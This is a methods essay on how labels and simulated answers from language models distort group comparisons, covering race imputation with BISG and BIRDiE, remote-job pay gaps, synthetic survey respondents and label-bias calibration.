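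Hard labels count everyone with the first surname as Black and everyone with the second as White, which gives a gap of 35 points. Weighting by the probabilities gives a gap of about 25 points, even though every probability is exactly right, because it assigns the same average to Black and White people who share a surname and so loses any difference between them.

A method that McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) propose in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* recovers the true gap in this case. They call it BIRDiE, for Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation. If b and w are the Democratic shares among Black and White residents, the two surnames give two equations:

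0.9b + 0.1w = 65%

0.2b + 0.8w = 30%

The only solution is b = 70% and w = 20%. With thousands of surnames, a program alternates between estimating each race's outcomes and updating each person's race probabilities using that person's outcome. For example, if a resident with even odds of being Black or White is a registered Democrat, the program would raise his probability of being Black to 78%.

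This works only if surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. Discrimination against certain names would break that assumption. Broad racial categories can break it too, since "Asian" covers people of Indian, Korean and Filipino descent, whose surnames and average incomes both differ. Uncorrected BISG instead requires race to be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname and place. McCartan and colleagues find that harder to believe, because race affects so much of life. In their own check on North Carolina voters, the true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points. The usual BISG estimate was 24.1 and BIRDiE's was 48.5.

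### A test on 19,998 voters

In November 2026, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested language models on the same problem. They drew 19,998 voters from North Carolina's voter file, which records the race that voters report: 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic, 2,998 Asian and 2,000 from other categories. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B, none of them a leading model by then, received each voter's name and a country code and had to name a category. (The prompt described every voter as an academic author.)

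In the sample, 20.4% of White voters and 73.3% of Black voters were registered Democrats, so the White share minus the Black share was −0.529, or −52.9 points. White voters were also 4.3 years older on average. Adding the published errors to these true gaps gives:

| Method | Registration gap (truly −52.9 points) | Age gap (truly 4.3 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard labels | −33.8 | 10.3 |
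| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard labels | −25.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hard labels | −18.5 | 4.8 |
| pyethnicity, hard labels | −27.2 | 3.8 |
| BISG, hard labels | −28.9 | 1.6 |
| BISG, weighting | −22.2 | 1.0 |
| BISG with BIRDiE | −54.9 | 3.8 |

Pyethnicity is a neural network trained on voter files. The BISG rows use each voter's census tract (a small area within a county) when the address could be matched to one.

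Across all the tools tested, hard labels understated the registration gap by 36% to 65%, and weighting by 58% to 81%. BIRDiE's estimates were within 0.03 of the true gap whether it used surnames alone, surnames and counties, or surnames and tracts. Its closest estimate, which used surnames and counties, was −54.1 points.

Much of the shrinkage in group differences comes from a bias towards one label. A tool that used only surnames labelled 82% of Black voters White. Based on its published error rates, the group it labelled White contained about 4,800 White voters and 4,100 Black voters, so that group's average would be a poor estimate of the average for White voters.

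The size of the shrinkage depends on the sample, which had equal numbers of Black and White voters. When Pipal and colleagues weighted the voters to match the state's racial make-up, Haiku's hard labels understated the registration gap by 25% instead of 36%. Qwen's figure barely changed, at 63%.

BIRDiE's success also depended on its settings. The main version assumes that members of one race register as Democrats at the same rate in every county. When Pipal and colleagues let the rates vary by county, the estimate based on surnames alone fell 12 points short. Half of the counties had fewer than 79 sampled voters, too few to separate the races when surnames gave such imprecise probabilities. With tract data, every version stayed within 2.3 points. Researchers who don't know the true gap can run several versions and treat widely differing estimates as a warning, but similar estimates can still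 be wrong.

Pipal and colleagues also combined the language models' answers with BISG. This raised the share of voters whose most likely race was correct from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, but it didn't clearly improve BIRDiE's estimates. BIRDiE's error on the registration gap was 3.4 to 5.4 points with the combined probabilities and 2.0 points without them, a difference that could be chance. One possible reason for the lack of improvement is that the language model uses the same surname as BISG, so the combination counts that evidence twice and the probabilities become overconfident.

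### When the model declines to answer

Haiku labelled only half of the voters. It answered "Unknown", an option in the prompt, for 29% of them and explicitly refused to label another 21%. It left 75% of Black voters and 68% of White voters without a usable label, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters.

Haiku's accuracy looks better than it is because Haiku didn't label every voter. It was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, excluding those from other categories, while pyethnicity was correct for 78.5% of all voters. On the voters Haiku labelled, however, pyethnicity was correct 90.0% of the time. When pyethnicity labelled only the half of voters it was most confident about, it was correct 94.1% of the time.

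Missing labels would only make the sample smaller if they were unrelated to the outcome. Here they were related to age, and Haiku's labels overstated the age gap by six years. Because the true race of every voter is on file, the error can be split exactly into two parts:

Δ̂ − Δ = [Δ̂ − Δ(S)] + [Δ(S) − Δ]

Δ is the true gap, Δ̂ is the gap according to the model's labels, and Δ(S) is the gap according to the true labels among only those voters the model labelled. The first bracket is the error from misclassification and the second is the error from selection. For Haiku and age, Δ(S) is 8.7 years, so the gap would have been about twice the true one even if Haiku had labelled all of those voters correctly. Selection accounts for 4.4 years of the 6.0-year error, and misclassification for the other 1.6.

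The "Unknown" answers caused almost all of the selection error. Black voters labeled "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so leaving them out lowered the average age of those who remained. Explicit refusals had the opposite effect, because the Black voters the model refused to classify averaged 47.5. Distinctive first names may be more common among younger Black voters, which would make older ones harder to classify, but the study could not test this.

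No single table of error rates by race can correct such an estimate, because the selection happens within each race. Filling in Haiku's missing labels with pyethnicity's corrected the age gap to 4.2 years. But it made the estimated registration gap less accurate, moving it from −33.8 points with Haiku alone to −26.7, because selection had caused only about 4 of the 19 points of error and pyethnicity mislabelled some of the voters it added.

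How often Haiku declines to label a voter also depends heavily on the prompt. In trials on 200 voters, it labelled between 1% and 82% of them depending on the wording, but the two prompts that reached 82% lowered its accuracy from 80% to about 60%. In another test, adding the voter's county, which should make the task easier, cut the share it labelled from 54% to 31%.

### Outcomes that depend on where people live

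*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, October 2026) is more favourable to language models. It gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the full names and counties of 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, then compared Black, Hispanic and Asian voters with White voters on three outcomes. The table shows the average error of the estimated gaps, in percentage points.

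| Method | Votes frequently | Lives in a higher-income area | Registered Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | 4.1 | 7.2 | 22.7 |
| BISG with BIRDiE | 3.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, hard labels | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10.8 |

In both studies, BIRDiE's estimates of gaps in party registration are closest to the truth, and estimates from a language model's hard labels are much too low. In North Carolina, the gap between Black and White voters was 58.3 points, but Gemini's labels gave an estimate of 40.5. That is 31% too low, close to Haiku's 36%.

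Gemini's labels did better than BIRDiE on turnout and neighbourhood income. Both outcomes vary strongly from place to place, but Dasanaike ran BIRDiE without location in its model of the outcome. This version assumes that name and place are unrelated to the outcome once race is known, which is plainly false for neighbourhood income.

The surname example shows what goes wrong if its two surnames are replaced with two equally large counties, one 90% Black and the other 20% Black. Suppose 30% of people in the first county and 65% in the second live in a higher-income area, regardless of race. The true gap between Black and White residents is then about 25 points, entirely because more Black residents live in the poorer county. BIRDiE's equations would attribute the whole difference between the counties to race and give a gap of 50 points. BIRDiE also overstated the gap in Florida, where Black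 voters were 28.6 points less likely than White voters to live in a higher-income area. It estimated the gap at 40.0 points, compared with 24.1 from Gemini's labels and 12.4 from uncorrected BISG.

BIRDiE can include location and might have done better with it. But the county results from Pipal and colleagues suggest that location helps only when there are many voters per place or the race probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

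Dasanaike attributes Gemini's advantage over BISG partly to how BISG uses addresses. BISG tends to label Black voters White when they live in wealthier neighbourhoods. With Gemini, this tendency was about half as strong in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina. It was no weaker in Florida, but Gemini's estimate there was still much better. Gemini also mixed the groups less. It correctly identified 82% of Florida's Black voters, compared with 67% for a version of BISG that also used first and middle names.

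Selection can't have had much effect, because the prompt offered no "Unknown" option. In a wider test of 35 models, at most 27 of 2,000 replies from any model in any state fell outside the list of categories.

Labels with a small average error can still get the direction of a group difference wrong. In North Carolina, Black voters were 2.3 points less likely than White voters to vote frequently, but under Gemini's labels they appeared 0.4 points more likely to.

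Results also depend on the model and its settings. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of a sample White, although only a quarter of the voters in it were. Its accuracy was 33%, compared with 73% with reasoning switched off. More reasoning can therefore make a model's preference for a label much stronger. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.5, by contrast, gained about two points of accuracy from high reasoning.

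### Do remote jobs pay more?

The same problem arises when the groups are treated and untreated. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, November 2026) used Qwen2.5 7B, without labelled examples, to classify 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as fully remote or not, then compared advertised salaries among similar jobs. With the model's labels, remote jobs paid 0.086 log points more, or about 9%. After a correction based on 650 postings read by a person and a second language model, the gap was about 0.14 log points, or 15%.

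Labeling errors make up a larger share of the smaller group. Farahat sorts the postings into ten equal cells by how likely the model was to label such a job remote. In the cell where remote work was rarest, according to a field that employers fill in, the model wrongly labeled 10 of 3,502 on-site jobs as remote. It labeled only 26 jobs remote in all, so 38% of its "remote" group was actually on-site. It also missed 44 of the 60 remote jobs, but these made up only 1.2% of the jobs it did not label remote. The regression also gives more weight to the smaller group. With 13% of jobs remote, 81% of the weight falls on the pay gap for remote jobs, and the model's labels raise this to 92% by making the group look half its true size.

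By Aigner's formula, then, false positives should be the main problem and misses nearly harmless. The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to pay, however, and here the missed remote jobs paid about 8% more than the ones the model found. The model recognised short postings that announced remote work at the top and often overlooked a single mention in a long one, and longer postings tended to be for better-paid jobs. Farahat therefore adds two terms:

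reported gap = (1 − FDR − FOR) × true gap + κ₁Δ₁ + κ₀Δ₀

Δ₁ is the average pay of the remote jobs the model found minus the average pay of the remote jobs it missed. Δ₀ is the average pay of the on-site jobs it wrongly flagged as remote minus the average pay of the other on-site jobs. The weight κ₁ is close to the share of remote jobs missed, and κ₀ is close to the false discovery rate (FDR). In the cell where remote work was rarest, the true gap was 0.417. Mixing remote and on-site jobs would by itself reduce the gap to 0.251. The missed remote jobs paid more than the ones the model found, which lowers the gap by another 0.139, and the false positives raise it by 0.029, leaving 0.141.

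Misses do so much harm because each one removes a well-paid job from the remote group and adds it to the on-site group. To measure this, Farahat treated the employers' field as the truth and repaired one kind of error at a time:

| Labels used | Estimated pay gap (log points) |
|---|---|
| Employers' field | 0.150 |
| Qwen's labels | 0.086 |
| Qwen's labels without the false positives | 0.077 |
| Qwen's labels without the misses | 0.153 |
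| As many misses in each cell, but chosen at random | 0.128 |

Removing the misses eliminated the bias, but doing the same for false positives didn't help. About two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed and one third from how many it missed. Researchers usually check precision by reading a sample of the flagged items, and this model would have passed that check because about 95% of the jobs it flagged were remote according to their text, but its recall was only 45%. Adding a simple rule that a posting is remote if its only location is "United States" raised recall to 72% and the estimated pay gap to 0.124.

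The corrected figure of 0.14 is uncertain. Its 95% intervals start at 0.075 or 0.082, depending on how one treats postings that don't mention remote work, so they include the uncorrected 0.086. The case for a large bias rests more on the employers' field, which also has errors. Of the jobs that Qwen seemed to flag wrongly, 86% were remote according to the text of the postings.

Recall isn't always a bigger concern than precision. Farahat calculates that if 3% of jobs are remote, the model misses half of them, and its errors are random, it takes about 33 misses to cause as much bias as one false positive. If the missed jobs pay more than the ones the model finds by half the true pay gap, it takes only 1.4. Researchers can't tell which case applies from the flagged items alone, because the misses are all among the unflagged items.

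## Are group differences also flattened when models predict what people would answer?

Some researchers ask a model what a person would say without giving it anything the person has written. The prompt contains a short profile, such as a 45-year-old conservative woman with a college degree, and a survey question, and the model answers in her place. Companies sell these simulated respondents as a cheaper substitute for surveys. Other researchers have models predict outcomes such as income or credit risk from a profile.

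If error rates were equal in both groups, the difference between the groups would shrink, as it does with labelled texts. But there is little reason to expect equal error rates when the prompt states the group and little else. For example, an error in how the model represents conservatives can affect the answers of every simulated conservative.

### Two kinds of flattening

"Flattening" can mean that the gaps between group averages shrink, or that the members of each group answer too much alike. A common measure, η² (eta squared), mixes the two. It is the share of all variation in the answers that group membership explains:

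η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Suppose two equally large groups average 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale. Each average is 0.5 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.5² = 0.25. If the standard deviation within each group is 2, the variance within groups is 4 and η² is 0.25/4.25, or about 6%. If the standard deviation is only 0.5 and the gap is still one point, η² is 0.25/0.50, or 50%. If the gap also fell to half a point, η² would still be 20%, so a model that shrinks both the gap between groups and the spread within them can look as if it exaggerates group differences.

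Simulated respondents' answers often vary much less than real people's. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to the World Values Survey had on average 23% to 24% of the standard deviation of real answers.

### Politics as destiny

A July 2026 benchmark seems to show models exaggerating group differences rather than flattening them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, the profiles of real participants in two surveys. Among Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in real attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call the simulated population a caricature.

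These percentages are η² values, so they can't show by themselves that the gaps widened. For gender roles, η² would rise from 10% to 60–69% with the same gaps if the standard deviation within political groups fell to 22–27% of its real size. That is close to the loss of variety in the World Values Survey simulation. Chen and colleagues also report Cramér's V, a measure of association that doesn't treat answers as numbers, but it can also rise when members of each group answer more alike.

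The benchmark also includes a direct measure of the gaps between groups, which is better evidence that the simulated gaps are wider. This measure is the difference between the highest and lowest group in the share of answers at the high end of the scale. With Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. On whether the government should provide for everyone, the gap between education levels was less than 5 points among real respondents and 74 points among simulated ones.

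The median ratios are probably too high because the simulated shares come from only about 100 profiles, or about 14 for each of the seven political categories, while the real shares come from thousands of people per question. If half of every category truly agreed with a statement, chance alone would put about 36 points between the highest and lowest category. The effect is weaker if simulated members of a category nearly all give the same answer. Chance can't explain a gap of 74 points, but it could account for part of a typical ratio.

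The other result comes from prompting for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer. Chen and colleagues found that Sonnet's overall distribution of answers then nearly matched the real one in the American survey, so its total variance must have been about right. Yet its median η², the share of variance that lies between groups, was still 10 percentage points above the human figure, which means the gaps between groups were wider.

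### Measuring both at once

In *Answering the persona, not the person* (November 2026), Suchecki and Florès separated the gaps between groups from the loss of variety. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The table sets the total variance of the real answers to 1. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

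| Source of answers | Variance explained by the profile | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Compared with real people, simulated people gave more different answers when their profiles differed and much more similar answers when their profiles were similar. Running the same prompt again did not restore the missing variety, because the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the remaining variance among real people.

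Personal values also accounted for a larger share of the predictable variation in the models' answers (more than half for Gemini and about seven tenths for GPT-5-mini) than in people's answers (about a third). Suchecki and Florès found that the models' predictions depended most on whichever part of the profile was closest in meaning to the question. The same simulation could therefore exaggerate differences between traditional and liberal people while understating differences between other groups.

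### Studies that find smaller gaps

*Necessary for What?* (2026), another November study, found that the median model predicted group differences about a fifth as large as the real ones in both surveys tested. In its examples, models missed a difference between racial groups, reversed one between religious groups and overstated one between income groups. On questions from the Pew Research Center, the median model reproduced 76% of 474 differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of 807 differences in attitudes.

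This seems to contradict the July benchmark, which found exaggerated differences in attitudes. Part of the conflict probably comes from how each study selects its comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared the highest and lowest simulated groups, which favours large simulated gaps. *Necessary for What?* counts only comparisons in which the human data support a difference, so it leaves out gaps that appear only in the simulated answers. Chance will also inflate some of the human differences, making the simulated ones look smaller by comparison. The groups may matter as well, since the July benchmark's most extreme American examples involve political views, which are close in meaning to many attitude questions.

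The usual accuracy scores would not answer this question, because they are barely affected by whether group differences survive. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) took real answers from different countries and moved each country's distribution towards the average until all were identical. The resulting error was only 9.3% of the median language model's error on the World Values Survey, and 2.3% on a personality questionnaire. A simulation with no differences between countries could therefore score far better than a typical model.

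### Who is lonelier?

Models can also reverse a gap between groups. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) tested three models against a 2022 survey of four European countries. Respondents reported how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated, and their answers added up to a loneliness score from 3 to 9. In every country, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than those aged 65 or over, by 1.00 points in France, 0.89 in Italy, 1.10 in Poland and 1.30 in Sweden.

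The models received only a country, an age group and the survey period. These are the results for France, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| Source of answers | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65+ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 5.09 | 6.02 | +0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.43 | 5.19 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.34 | 3.40 | −0.93 |

Mistral reversed the age gap in loneliness in France, Italy and Poland, and predicted almost no gap in Sweden. Terra reversed the gap in Italy and Poland and shrank it in France and Sweden. Both models greatly overestimated loneliness among older people, which fits the common belief that loneliness mainly affects them. DeepSeek got the direction right in every country but underestimated loneliness in both age groups. In France and Italy, it did so by similar amounts, so the predicted gap was close to the real one.

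Terra seems to contain better information than its simulated answers suggest. When Li and colleagues asked it to estimate the distribution of scores for a whole age group, its estimates gave a gap of −0.95 for France. The size of the French gap is uncertain, however, because a second survey that recruited people from online panels found a gap of −0.52.

### Predictions made before the survey

A model's training text may include published survey results. To rule this out, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions before residents of the Baltimore area answered them. They built 1,271 simulated respondents, each from a real person's profile and answers to 258 questions a year earlier. They then used a rank correlation to test whether the predictions put the new questions in the right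 order by the size and direction of the difference between two groups, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relationship.

The last two columns compare the average size of the predicted and real gaps, ignoring direction. They are calculated from the published results for the 21 questions that allowed every comparison, and are approximate because the published variances are rounded.

| Groups compared | Rank correlation | Correct direction | Predicted ÷ real gap, in standard deviations | Predicted ÷ real gap, in scale points |
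|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 86% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Black and White residents | 0.68 | 86% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 71% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 52% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The two ratios differ because the study measures the real gap in standard deviations of the real answers and the predicted gap in standard deviations of the simulated ones. Simulated answers varied less, so the same gap in scale points is larger when expressed in their standard deviations. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, city residents were about 13 points less satisfied with local businesses than county residents, and the model predicted a gap of about 11 points. In standard deviations, however, the real gap was 0.48 and the predicted gap was 0.65, about a third larger.

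Some predicted gaps were too wide by either measure. The model predicted that full-time workers would be 0.95 standard deviations more satisfied with local businesses than unemployed people, but the real difference was 0.06. Only 51 unemployed people took part, so that figure is imprecise, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

The model predicted the direction of gaps better than their size. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the gap alone, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.48 for city and county residents and close to zero for the other three comparisons. The result for ideology was poor partly because the questions mostly concerned everyday local matters on which conservatives and liberals differed little. Even two random halves of the human sample agreed only weakly on which questions divided conservatives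 and liberals most (0.35).

### When everyone gets the same label

Label bias can erase a gap between groups. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to classify applicants in a German credit dataset as good or bad risks. It labelled 98.0% of the women and 98.4% of the men good. Its accuracy was 47% for women and 56% for men, about what guessing would achieve.

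The published rates imply that 45% of the women and 57% of the men in the test were good risks. The model called almost everyone a good risk, so the gap of about 12 points shrank to 0.4 in its labels. This also made the model look almost perfectly fair by two standard measures, because it gave both sexes the favourable label about equally often and recognised nearly all the good risks in each.

The same model produced a wide gap on another task. Liu and colleagues had it predict whether people convicted of crimes would reoffend, and it gave the favourable label to 40% of African Americans and 82% of everyone else. This 42-point gap was wider than the gaps of 27 and 28 points from two conventional classifiers trained on the data.

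Hard labels from newer models can exaggerate a gap even more. In *Can Zero-Shot LLMs Predict Child Malnutrition?* (2026), Kabir and Haque had GPT-4o-mini use survey records to predict whether 17,106 Bangladeshi children were stunted (much too short for their age). The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts and the model's error rates.

| Household wealth | Really stunted | Predicted stunted |
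|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 45% | 100% |
| Second fifth | 38% | 98% |
| Middle fifth | 33% | 69% |
| Fourth fifth | 28% | 47% |
| Richest fifth | 20% | 20% |

In the model's predictions, the gap in stunting between the poorest and the richest children grew from 26 points to 80, and the model made the same prediction for every one of the poorest children. Removing the wealth category from the prompt hardly helped. The model still called about 95% of the poorest children stunted, probably because details such as the parents' education also indicate poverty.

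### Why one habit can shrink or widen a gap

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), offer a clue to how the same kind of model can do both. They had 17 models predict facts about Americans from census records, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, and read off the probabilities of the two answer letters. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave scores bunched around 0.5. Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, often gave scores near 0 or 1 even when the profile left the answer very uncertain. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people by income equally well, but the base version's confidence was 7 points too low on average and the instruction-tuned version's was 22 points too high. (Asking for a numerical probability instead of a letter made most instruction-tuned models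 better calibrated.)

Scores like these could shrink, widen or erase gaps between groups, although Cruz and colleagues did not set out to measure such gaps. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another have a high income, and the model is given only each person's group. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 would shrink the gap from 20 points to 4, while scores of 0.95 and 0.05 would widen it to 90. If the true shares were 80% and 60%, an instruction-tuned model might give both groups 0.95, which would erase the gap.

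Caricature is therefore most likely when the profile contains a trait obviously linked to the question and the model predicts a different typical answer for each group. Politics and gender roles fit this description, as do poverty and stunting. Compression is more likely when the model predicts the same typical answer for both groups, or strongly favors one label for everybody. If the predicted typical answer is wrong, as with loneliness in old age, the gap may reverse. No study has tested this rule directly, and it would have been hard to predict from it that GPT-4.1 would portray unemployed people as so unhappy with their local shops. A stronger model does not necessarily help, since Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the influence of group membership more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. To find out which error a simulation makes, researchers need real answers from each group and should compare the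 averages and the spread separately.

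## Does adjusting the model's label probabilities remove the preference?

If a model favours "yes" by the same amount on every input, a user who can read its probabilities could measure that bias and subtract it. Since 2021, researchers have proposed many versions of this correction, called label-bias calibration, and most need no labelled data. These methods can change a large share of a classifier's labels, but the changes are not always improvements.

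### One cut-off, several ways to set it

With two labels, the classifier's choice depends on s(x), the log-odds of "yes" against "no", which the label-collapse study called separation. Without a correction, the label is "yes" whenever s(x) is above 0. Guo and Yuan point out that the standard corrections all replace 0 with another cut-off, c. The corrections differ in how they set c.

The oldest is contextual calibration, from the 2021 work on GPT-3 by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues. The user keeps the prompt but replaces the input with something that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. The average of the resulting label probabilities is p̂(y), and the user divides by it:

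score(y) = p(y | x, C) / p̂(y)

Suppose the content-free input gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3, like the blank review earlier. A real input with 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "yes" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "no", so its label flips to "no". In log-odds, c is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the input's value is lower, at log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. After the adjustment, an input is labeled "yes" only if its original "yes" probability is above 0.7.

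Domain-context calibration, from Fei and colleagues, uses the same division but replaces "N/A" with random words drawn from the texts to be classified. The user makes 20 of these random texts, each of average length, and averages the label probabilities over them. This should also remove any label preference caused by the topic's vocabulary.

Batch calibration does without artificial inputs. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimate the preference from a batch of M real, unlabelled inputs:

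score(y) = log p(y | x, C) − (1/M) Σ log p(y | xᵢ, C)

For two labels, c is the average log-odds across the batch. The user can compute it once at the end or update it as inputs arrive.

Prior matching, which Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) describe in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, also uses real unlabelled inputs. It gives each label a weight α and rescales:

p′(y | x) = α(y) p(y | x, C) / Σ α(k) p(k | x, C)

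A program searches for the weights that make each label's average p′(y | x) over all inputs equal its target share. The target is an equal share for every label unless the user has a better estimate. With two labels, the cut-off is log(α(no)/α(yes)).

Normalized contextual calibration deals with labels of several tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense first take the geometric mean of each label's n token probabilities and then divide by the same quantity for content-free inputs:

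score(y) = P(y | x, C)^(1/n) / P̂(y)^(1/n)

Here P is the product of the token probabilities, and the denominator is an average over five content-free inputs. If every label is a single token, this is ordinary contextual calibration.

A single cut-off can't change how the model ranks the inputs. Lowering it raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. If a model gives hateful and harmless posts similar scores, no choice of c will separate them, although the right c could still give the correct total number of hateful posts. The measured difference between groups is proportional to tpr − fpr, so a correction helps comparisons only if the new cut-off increases tpr − fpr.

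### Tests on models from 2023 and 2024

Early results with real unlabelled inputs were good. Liusie and colleagues ran FlanT5 large, an older instruction-following model, with six prompts per task and dozens of label-word choices. Averaged over these, prior matching raised accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews from 78.8% to 90.9%, close to the 91.2% from the best cut-off chosen using labelled data. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 78.5%, against a best possible 79.4%. Using an empty string instead of the unlabelled texts worked nearly as well (89.1% and 75.2%). However, FlanT5 had trained on similar tasks, so its probabilities may have been unusually informative, which would make a new cut-off more effective. Zhou and colleagues also reported good results. They tested Google's PaLM 2 with one labelled example in the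 prompt, and batch calibration had the best average across 13 tasks of the methods they compared.

Reif and Schwartz ran a much broader test, with 279 tasks and ten models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B. They measured how uneven accuracy was across classes with a metric called RSD. Before any correction, RSD with two examples or none was at least 0.6 for every model and around 0.9 for base models. They report an RSD of around 0.4 with eight examples, although the base version of Llama 2 7B still averaged 0.69, and further examples hardly helped.

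Contextual calibration, the original method, brought little or no gain in performance and made label bias substantially worse in the instruction-tuned models. This is discouraging because almost everyone who classifies text by prompt now uses an instruction-tuned model. Domain-context calibration often helped when the prompt contained few examples or none, but it mostly failed for instruction-tuned models when the prompt contained eight or more.

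Reif and Schwartz suspected that the older methods' artificial inputs were the problem, because instruction-tuned models rarely see a bare "N/A" or a jumble of words in training. They tried a method that uses the labelled examples already in the prompt. It removes one example at a time, has the model classify it using the others, and averages the resulting probabilities, first within each true class and then across classes. With eight or sixteen examples, this leave-one-out calibration beat both older methods by a wide margin. That fits their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the improvement could also come from the labels, which the older methods don't use. RSD still remained considerable, and no method they tried removed the bias.

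*Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful of the early comparisons for zero-shot classification. It tested three small instruction-tuned models on 13 datasets that require relating two texts, for example by deciding whether one follows from the other. Batch calibration improved Llama 2 7B's scores on all 13. It improved Mistral 7B's scores on 11, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.2 points, though several of the gains were under one point. Contextual calibration was erratic. On CB, a small collection of such sentence pairs, it raised Mistral's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% but lowered Phi-3 mini's from 39.3% to 10.7%, well below the accuracy expected from guessing.

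Li and colleagues' own method works only on inputs made up of two texts. It compares the probability of each label given both texts with its probability given either text alone. This adjustment varies from input to input, so it can change the ranking as well as the cut-off. The method beat the best of the other methods on 9 to 12 of the 13 datasets, depending on the model, but it needs two extra runs per input.

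### Long labels

Dividing by a content-free baseline goes badly wrong when labels have several tokens. In their 2025 test, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense gave Llama 3.1 8B five labelled examples and compared raw probabilities with the two versions of contextual calibration. These are the macro-F1 scores on six of the eight datasets:

| Dataset | Number of labels | Raw probabilities | Contextual calibration | Normalized version |
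|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 42.3 | 23.9 | 38.2 |
| Yahoo | 10 | 61.3 | 8.1 | 65.1 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 83.4 | 1.0 | 92.5 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 37.8 | 0.1 | 59.5 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 55.9 | 1.0 | 73.1 |
| Average of all eight | | 54.2 | 15.4 | 63.5 |

An invented example shows how the collapse happens. Suppose "Health" has a content-free probability of 0.05 and the three-token label "Business & Finance" has one of 0.0001. A question about back pain raises these to 0.40 and 0.001. "Health" is 400 times as probable, but contextual calibration selects "Business & Finance" because its probability grew 10-fold and that of "Health" only 8-fold. The normalized version takes the cube root of the 10-fold growth, which is 2.2. That is less than 8, so it selects "Health".

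Normalization hurt performance on AG News and SST-5, where the five examples already showed the model every label. In zero-shot tests, it still performed better than the alternatives on most datasets and models. But the prompts in this study never listed the possible labels. Most users do list them, which gives the model information that normalization would otherwise have to supply, so normalization may help them less.

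### What the newest tests found

Guo and Yuan's October 2026 study of label collapse included 86 combinations of model and label words with eight examples in the prompt. In 45 of them, the model gave nearly every input the same label. The table counts how many of these each method brought back to a reasonable balance:

| Method | Two labels (45 collapsed) | Four labels (894 collapsed) |
|---|---|---|
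| Contextual calibration | 16 | 49 |
| Domain-context calibration | 16 | not reported |
| Zero-shot log-odds of the same input as cut-off | 4 | not reported |
| Batch calibration | 45 | 824 |

Batch calibration's perfect score is largely due to Guo and Yuan's balanced test sets. A cut-off at the average log-odds puts roughly half of the inputs on each side almost automatically, and half was the correct share. The recovery of accuracy in 36 of the 45 cases is more informative. In those cases, the model could still distinguish the inputs, but one fixed offset had been hiding this. In the other nine, the scores contained no usable information about the input once the offset was removed.

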